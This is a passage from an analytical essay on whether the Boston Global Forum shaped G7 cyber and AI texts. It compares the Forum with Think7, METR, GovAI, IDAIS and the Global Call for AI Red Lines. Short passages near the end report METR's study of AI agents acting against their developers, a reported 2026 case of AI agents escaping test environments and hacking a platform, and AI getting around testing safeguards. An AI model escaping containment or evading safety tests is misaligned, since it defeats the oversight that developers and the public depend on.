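| 6. Recognise that policymaking needs academics and industry experts "on an equal footing" | A "multi-stakeholder approach" to internet governance, with no mention of equal footing | Partly met |

Some of these marks are debatable. The third request could be marked absent on a strict reading, and the annex's line on "awareness raising" might count towards the fifth. On the fourth, the leaders' main declaration also set up a G7 working group on cyber, which is arguably a mechanism.

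The G7 clearly met only one of the BGF's requests, and it was the least original. The BGF's more distinctive ideas were in an appendix. They included a norm from the ECCC against wrongly damaging another nation's reputation, and guidelines from Microsoft under which governments would report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. The appendix also proposed "threat reduction centers" with secure lines to their counterparts abroad, so that operators who already knew each other could judge a rival's intentions during a crisis. None of these ideas appear in the G7's annex, which also doesn't mention the ECCC or the BGF.

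The BGF's own experts evidently did not think the G7 had granted their fourth request. That December, Cytryn, Choucri and colleagues (2016) complained in *Preventing Cyber Conflict* that the formal communiqué lacked statements on cyber conflict. The BGF repeated the complaint in *Cyber Conflict and Fake News* (2017), its submission to the 2017 summit at Taormina in Italy, and proposed a "Taormina Plan" to fill the gap. The complaint was a little harsh, because the annex does back measures to reduce the risk of conflict.

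### Where the shared wording came from

The GGE listed eleven norms in its report of July 2015. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams, and they should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure comes under attack. Experts from 20 countries wrote the report, including experts from every G7 member except Canada and Italy. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, which includes every G7 country, met in Antalya, Turkey. They welcomed the report, affirmed that international law applies to what states do online, and agreed that no country should steal intellectual property by computer to give its companies an advantage.

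All seven governments had therefore accepted the substance of the BGF's first request two months before the BGF-G7 initiative began. Savage and colleagues were open about this. They reprinted both official texts in their appendices and asked the G7 to help spread the norms to countries that had not joined the negotiations.

The wording points to the same origin. The annex's sentence on intellectual property is identical to the G20's, including the phrase "intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The BGF had shortened that phrase to "for commercial purposes" in its own list of norms. The sentence on the GGE has a precedent in the G7's *Joint Communiqué* (2016), which the foreign ministers issued in Hiroshima on 11 April. Like the annex, the ministers called on all states "to be guided by the assessments and recommendations" of the experts' report and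 encouraged countries to join the Budapest Convention.

The April communiqué is an imperfect comparison because the Boston Global Forum (BGF) could in principle have influenced it. On 21 March, three weeks before the ministers met, the BGF had urged the G7 to encourage adoption of the G20 and GGE norms. But the March proposals do not contain the ministers' sentence, and their key norms for states came from the same two official texts, apart from three taken from the ECCC. At most, the BGF could have reminded the seven governments of something they had already agreed to.

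Cybersecurity hardly needed a reminder to keep it on the G7's crowded agenda. Leaders first raised it in 2006, when the G7 was still the G8, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Japan, the host, already had a 2014 cybersecurity law and a 2015 strategy. Abe described the strategy in his message to the BGF, which the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Japanese Prime Minister to be honored* reproduces.

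The phrase "during peacetime", in the G7's promise to promote norms of responsible behaviour, is probably the best candidate for wording borrowed from the BGF. Neither the GGE's recommendations nor the April communiqué included that limit, but the BGF's paper said that governments had been developing norms "particularly for peacetime use". The evidence is weak, since Savage and colleagues were describing what governments were already doing. The phrase would also be an awkward success to claim, because Paul Meyer objected in the ICT4Peace Foundation's *The G7 and Cyberspace* that the limit left civilians with less protection once a war had started.

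### What the BGF claimed, and what would prove it

At first the BGF claimed very little influence. Boston Global Forum's *G7 leaders approve historic cybersecurity agreement* (2016) describes it as one of "a number of organizations" that had submitted recommendations. Savage called the agreement "very significant" in an interview with Roll Call, a Washington newspaper, but he was praising the G7 rather than the BGF.

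A year later, Maness, Reveron and two colleagues, including Savage, made a stronger claim in *Creating a Safe and Prosperous Cyberspace*, writing that participating countries "considered norms recommended by the Boston Global Forum". The only source they cite for this is the 2016 paper, which all four had worked on. That paper shows what the BGF sent but doesn't show what anyone did with it. They also listed thirteen passages from the leaders' declaration under the heading "The G7 Ise-Shima Leaders' Cyber Norms". A reader could easily conclude that the G7 had adopted the BGF's "Ise-Shima Norms", though the leaders had never used that name.

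The claim that the paper was "considered" may well be true, since an official would only have had to read it. It is harder to tell whether the G7's text would have been different without it. Similar wording doesn't settle this, because both sides drew on the same earlier documents. An adviser who wants to report success also has good reason to ask for things that governments are about to do anyway, and the more often he does so, the more influential he will look.

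Better evidence would be two drafts of the annex, one from before the BGF's proposals arrived and one from after, with a BGF passage only in the second. An email from a Japanese official recommending one of the BGF's points would also do, as would a phrase that only the BGF was using. If the leaders had called their principles the "Ise-Shima Norms", for example, there would be little doubt about the BGF's influence.

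Some of the evidence comes from people who say they helped with the drafting. In Security Affairs' *G7 Declaration on Responsible States Behavior in Cyberspace*, a security expert reported that he had been a member of the group that worked on the norms in that 2017 declaration. He is also describing his own influence, but he names a specific role, which the other members could confirm or deny.

G7 drafts rarely become public, so the lack of a record showing the BGF's influence does not prove that it had none. Without such a record, though, the burden of proof falls on the BGF, which is best placed to publish any reply it received. It has publicised handing its reports to consuls general, but apparently not any reply from a summit's organisers.

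### Artificial intelligence at Charlevoix

The 2018 summit is a better test, because the BGF's 7-Layer Model report proposed a ban on autonomous AI weapons, which the G7 had not already agreed to. Dukakis gave the report to David Alward, Canada's consul general in Boston, on 25 April, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. The leaders met at Charlevoix in Quebec just over six weeks later.

The conference agenda from the Boston Global Forum (2018) set aside five minutes at 9 a.m. to hand the report to Canada. The talk on the report was scheduled for an hour later, followed by a general discussion. The speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, but if the conference kept to schedule, Canada received the report before he or anyone else there could suggest changes. The 2016 initiative had at least begun with months of online talks.

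At Charlevoix, G7 leaders made twelve commitments on AI in the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most concern growth and inclusion: investment in research, retraining for workers, help for small companies to adopt AI, and a larger role for women in developing it. In the last commitment, the leaders oppose forced technology transfer and unjustified rules on where companies must store data. None of the commitments covers weapons, a treaty or "AI Citizens", and the leaders encouraged voluntary codes of conduct rather than the audits the BGF wanted.

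The two texts overlap on safety, transparency, accountability and privacy. As their sources, the leaders cited a declaration that G7 ministers made in Turin in 2017 and a statement on AI that the innovation ministers made in Montreal in March 2018. They did not cite the BGF. The G7 (2018) published the Montreal statement on 28 March, four weeks before the BGF handed over its report. The Montreal statement already covers privacy, accountability, safety and the misuse of AI, and its phrase "guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes" appears word for word in the leaders' Charlevoix text. The day before the summit, Canada and France reaffirmed the Montreal statement in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

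The Montreal ministers also used footnotes to credit outside research they drew on. They cited the Brookfield Institute, a Canadian think tank, on automation and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers on the economic value of AI. These footnotes show that a G7 text can credit an outside body's work, but G7 texts do not always have footnotes, so a missing credit proves little by itself.

The BGF's timing was also poor. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, had sent its own recommendations for the Montreal meeting in March, before the ministers had settled the main text. In its *2018 G7 “Preparing for Jobs of the Future” Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018), ITI encouraged AI development and cautioned governments against "getting ahead of domestic policymaking". The Charlevoix text, with its voluntary codes and open markets, is much closer to ITI's position than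 to the BGF's. That doesn't prove ITI's influence, any more than the GGE passage proves the BGF's in 2016.

### Later summits

For the 2019 summit in France, the BGF changed its request. In *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019*, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) argued that most writing on AI neglected its potential to improve government, and that G7 members were among the countries best placed to lead. Their initiative consisted of AI-Government, AI-Citizen and an AI Government Index. Unlike a ban on weapons, most of this would not require a government to give anything up.

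The document took the same route as before. Arnaud Mentré, the French consul general in Boston, accepted it at a Harvard conference on 25 April, and the BGF announced the submission in *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019). One of the ten co-authors, Paul Nemitz, was a principal adviser at the European Commission, which attends G7 summits. He was probably a more useful contact than the consul, but no known French or Commission document credits the initiative.

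In February 2025 the BGF went to Macron's AI Action Summit in Paris, which was separate from the G7. Its session, "Government 24/7: How AI Might Best Transform Governance", was on the programme of the École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL), one of France's most selective universities. The university's speaker page, *Tuan Nguyen Anh*, lists the session for 90 minutes on the afternoon of 11 February, with no seats left. Takaichi and Tang were among the BGF's speakers, along with a former French minister and Cabo Verde's secretary of state for the digital economy.

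The BGF's account of the result is less reliable. *AIWS Government 24/7 Recognized as a Key Component* (Boston Global Forum, 2025) says that the BGF's model of government was "recognized as a key element" of an initiative called "Creating a New Paris of Enlightenment" at the summit. The BGF wrote that initiative itself, as a tribute to Macron and the people of France, so it was recognising its own model, at a session it had helped to organise.

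The BGF's two articles on the 2026 summit at Évian, France, report no submission, although AI was high on the agenda and both the host and another leader, Takaichi, had won BGF awards. (At Ise-Shima, the host, Abe, and another leader, Merkel, had also won them.) The articles compare the leaders' discussions with the "AIWS Trust Order", a framework that the BGF had outlined in a white paper in March and launched in Tokyo on 12 June, days before the summit.

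At Évian, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American AI models. Boston Global Forum's *The Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026) suggests that this shows the world "now arriving at the very questions" the BGF had raised earlier in the year. The same article also gives a much simpler explanation, which is that the United States had just cut off foreign access to those models and its allies wanted it back. The BGF also concedes that the scheme and its own Trust Order "are not the same thing", so in this case the texts are not even similar.

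The outsiders admitted to the Évian summit were heads of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, noted that it was only the second summit in the G7's 52 years at which leaders met business representatives in a formal session. The BGF itself reported that even these executives came away without binding commitments.

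### The recognised route

Think tanks have an official channel to the G7, called Think7, whose organisers change with the host country. The European Council on Foreign Relations and IDDRI, a French institute for sustainable development, chaired it in 2026, with plans to involve more than 50 organisations from the G7 and nine other countries (IDDRI, 2026). In its accounts of its summit work, the BGF does not mention taking part in Think7.

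The two routes differ mainly in whom they reach. A consul general looks after his country's interests in one region, and can forward a report but does not negotiate the summit text. In 2025 Think7 presented its recommendations to Canada's sherpa, who was leading the country's G7 presidency, according to the Canadian Business Journal (2025). The recommendations drew on more than 20 policy briefs, and one of the task forces behind them dealt with AI and quantum technology. The 2026 organisers also kept a dated list of their meetings, which an outsider could check with the officials concerned. IDDRI records sessions with the G7's Resilience Task Force on 30 January and its Working Group on Accountability and Reporting on 7 May, as well as presentations at the French embassies in London and Berlin.

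Access of this kind still doesn't guarantee results. Think7 met in Quebec City on 22–23 May 2018, even later than the BGF's handover. Think 7's *The T7/I7 Quebec Declaration on Global Governance* (2018) makes no recommendation specifically on AI, although the leaders were about to issue a whole statement on it. Think7 did ask them to consider a global minimum corporate tax rate. G7 finance ministers backed one three years later, but only after long negotiations at the OECD, so the declaration probably deserves little of the credit.

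Think tanks with better access than the BGF are also tempted to read summit texts in their own favour. *In the Wake of Évian*, by the French development research foundation FERDI, says that FERDI contributed to the preparations and that the G7's declarations "reflect several positions that we have long advocated". That wording no more proves influence than the BGF's does. Think7 has the advantage of sending its recommendations to the people who negotiate the text, while the BGF has mostly relied on a consul in Boston to pass on its own.

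## How other AI governance organisations seek influence

Tuan compares the BGF with research and campaign groups rather than with Think7. In his 2025 interview with Weldon, he said that its "implementation-oriented solutions" set it apart from "purely academic or advocacy groups". Yasuhide Nakayama, the former Japanese minister, called its work "not a theoretical pursuit but an action-based mission". Weldon's article gives no example of a government rule based on an AIWS text, so the claim is worth checking by comparing the BGF with such groups.

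METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) do research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public appeal that began in 2025. Both rely on eminent people, as the BGF does.

| Organisation | Who speaks | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGF | Former leaders, scholars, award winners | Codes, models and accords | Consuls, award winners, conference guests |
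| METR | Its own researchers | Tests of AI models, risk reports | AI companies, government bodies, the public |
| GovAI | Its own researchers and fellows | Policy research, trained people | Governments, AI companies, international bodies |
| IDAIS | Senior Western and Chinese scientists | Joint statements | Mainly governments |
| Global Call | Nobel laureates, former leaders, AI researchers | A short appeal, workshops | Governments, largely through the UN |

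The harder question is what effect an outsider can trace.

### Two research groups

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, measures what AI models can do. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes, a risk outsiders can barely see. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR information about how they used these agents. Where success was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

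Four competitors let an outside group examine how they use their own systems, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought its work useless. Their participation is a documented use of METR, but it does not show that any company changed a safety rule afterwards. METR also lists a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute and technical help for the European AI Office, both public bodies that could confirm or deny the connection.

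One weakness of METR's method is that it relies on the companies it assesses for access to their models, which they could withdraw. METR stated that its published report disclosed any omissions important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

GovAI works more slowly and on a wider range of subjects. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million in 2025, more than a hundred times what the Dukakis Institute spent in 2024. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff.

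A December 2025 report by Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, is a good example of the work this money funds. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government cannot judge how worried to be from a test score alone. Righetti built a simple model from historical cases and expert estimates to translate test scores into levels of risk. He considered a case in which AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which he equated with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar median estimates, though everyone was highly uncertain. A regulator who rejected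 these numbers could still see which test result would matter and argue about each step of the calculation.

GovAI's best evidence of influence is that one of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. GovAI also lent two people to the OECD's foresight unit and others to the British government's technology department. GovAI is the source for these claims, as the BGF is for its own, but GovAI's claims describe posts inside official bodies, where people wrote or advised on official texts. They do not show what, if anything, Anderljung changed in the code.

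*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, also provides some outside confirmation. It thanks Robert Trager and his team for "invaluable" advice and support in preparing the agency's AI Governance Dialogue. Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance but also co-directs an institute at Oxford, so GovAI can claim only part of the credit.

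GovAI also seeks influence through training. It reports 81 participants in its three-month fellowships in 2025 (its director's letter gives 74), from 18,000 applications. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In 2025, people from its programmes went on to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. GovAI helps people start their careers, whereas the BGF mostly recruits politicians at or after the height of theirs. Training takes years to produce influence, and it is hard to know how many participants would have found such jobs anyway.

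### Two groups with famous names

IDAIS works more like the BGF. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the participants. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has also taken part.

The scientists' statements are short but fairly specific. In Beijing in 2024 they recommended "red lines", meaning things AI must never do or people must never do with it. One would restrict systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. Later that year, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund independent research on how to verify safety claims. According to IDAIS, their most recent listed meeting, in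 Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

The ITU, a UN agency, wrote that statements from unofficial dialogues "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", and gave the first two IDAIS statements as examples. This is better evidence of influence than the BGF has for any of its texts, because the ITU had no part in writing the statements. But the remark is about unofficial dialogues in general, and no known government or company rule credits IDAIS.

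The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from the largest AI companies, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list has since passed 300 and includes former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Signatories from the BGF's own circle include Audrey Tang; Max Tegmark, who spoke at the BGF's 2018 conference; and Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy was once part of the Dukakis Institute. Since the two projects can attract some of the same people, they must differ partly in what they ask those people to sign.

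The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025) urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot switch off. They proposed that talks in 2026 move from a February summit in India to a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and then to a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. A treaty, national regulators and an international inspection body would share enforcement.

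After the launch, the organisers say, they held six workshops in five countries within six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. They also report that a UNESCO network of civil society groups and academics set up a subgroup on red lines, which is the closest the appeal has come to official use.

Governments moved in the Global Call's direction in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to building ways to shut their models down, and its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive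 results of their safety tests in a standard format.

The evidence for counting this as a success for the appeal is thin. The Paris signatories named five earlier efforts they were building on, including the September leaders' call and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They did not name the Global Call or use the phrase "red lines". They did not name the BGF either, although winners of its awards lead two of the nine governments, those of France and Japan. The shutdown commitment resembles one of the Global Call's examples, but the organisers had taken that example from guidelines published in 2018. A shared older source also weakens the BGF's claims about Ise-Shima.

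Recent incidents involving AI systems are a more obvious cause, and they probably did more to move governments than any list of signatures. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders themselves pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards.

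The main demand looks almost certain not to be met by its deadline. In late November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The United States is also opposed. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

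In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with AI Safety Connect during the same week, the organisers welcomed the leaders' call but were careful not to present it as their own achievement. They also made a narrower demand about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. Companies currently set and judge their own limits on it, and the statement asks governments to replace these with a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

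### The case against convening without technical work

Critics of the BGF's method can point out that governments could agree with most of its principles without doing anything differently. Nakayama told Weldon, for example, that AI "should support people; it must never dominate them", and no government would object to that. Governments object when a proposal might bind them, as Kratsios did. The BGF has made such proposals, including one in 2018 to ban autonomous weapons, but it has not kept pressing them.

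The BGF's texts also give a regulator little to apply. The audits in its Social Contract, for example, are loosely defined. GovAI's researchers, by contrast, helped propose STREAM, a standard for how companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. An official could copy such a standard into guidance, or at least check a company's report against it. The BGF's "Abe Financial AI Protocol" also lacks this kind of detail. Weldon describes it as a standardised framework to stop "ethical arbitrage" in finance across the G7 and G20, by which the BGF presumably means moving business to wherever ethical rules are weakest. To apply it, a bank supervisor would need to know which transactions it covers and what records a bank must keep.

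Political leaders need ideas they can grasp quickly, especially now that so many of them talk about AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with five statements four years earlier. Few of those speakers will read a model of bioterrorism risk, but a short text can still contain a definite request. The Global Call takes a couple of minutes to read and includes a date.

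Defenders can also argue that meetings lead to work that nobody traces back to them. A minister hears an idea over dinner, an adviser writes it up months later, and by then no one remembers the dinner. This surely happens, and GovAI relies on it too, since it held a reception in Paris and a roundtable in London under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. But the argument applies equally to anyone who organises such meetings. Although it is a reason not to conclude that the BGF has had no influence, it doesn't suggest that the BGF has had more than others. The BGF also publicises its guests and speeches much more than most private dialogues do, so one would expect at least a few guests or speakers to have mentioned a result by now.

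Research groups, like the BGF, struggle to prove their influence. GovAI writes that it "engaged with" policymakers on subjects from exports to data centres, which is no more informative than the BGF's accounts of its conferences. Its clearest figures are for papers, fellows and events, not changed rules. Donors and readers should be as sceptical of these figures as of an awards ceremony. Still, research can be useful even when nobody in government acts on it. Other researchers can correct Righetti's estimate or use METR's findings, whereas an accord has little use unless a government takes it up.

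### Famous names and missing detail

These criticisms conflate the BGF's reliance on eminent people with the lack of technical content in its texts, but the first need not cause the second. IDAIS has equally famous signatories, yet it recommended a limit on AI that copies itself. It probably helps that its best-known members are AI experts. A former president can get a text noticed but can't easily judge whether a technical threshold is set at the right level.

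The BGF also has people who could do this. Besides Pearl and Cerf, it has Cansu Canca, an AIWS board member at Northeastern University who co-authored a study of how language models may produce harmful content despite their safety features, as Weldon mentions. In its texts, the BGF could use a finding like that to demand, for instance, that companies repeat the test before each release and publish the result. That would take expert time, but much less money than running a laboratory.

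Relying on eminent people explains some of the BGF's difficulties. Signatures attract attention without obliging anyone to act, and they make it hard to tell who persuaded whom. IDAIS and the Global Call have the same problems, and neither has demonstrably led to a binding rule. More precise wording would not have solved these problems for the BGF, and fewer people might have signed.

The missing detail also means that nobody can tell when the BGF has failed. If governments have not agreed on red lines by 31 December 2026, the Global Call's organisers will have publicly missed their target and will have to explain why or change their approach. The BGF once took the same risk by setting a deadline for the 7-Layer Model.
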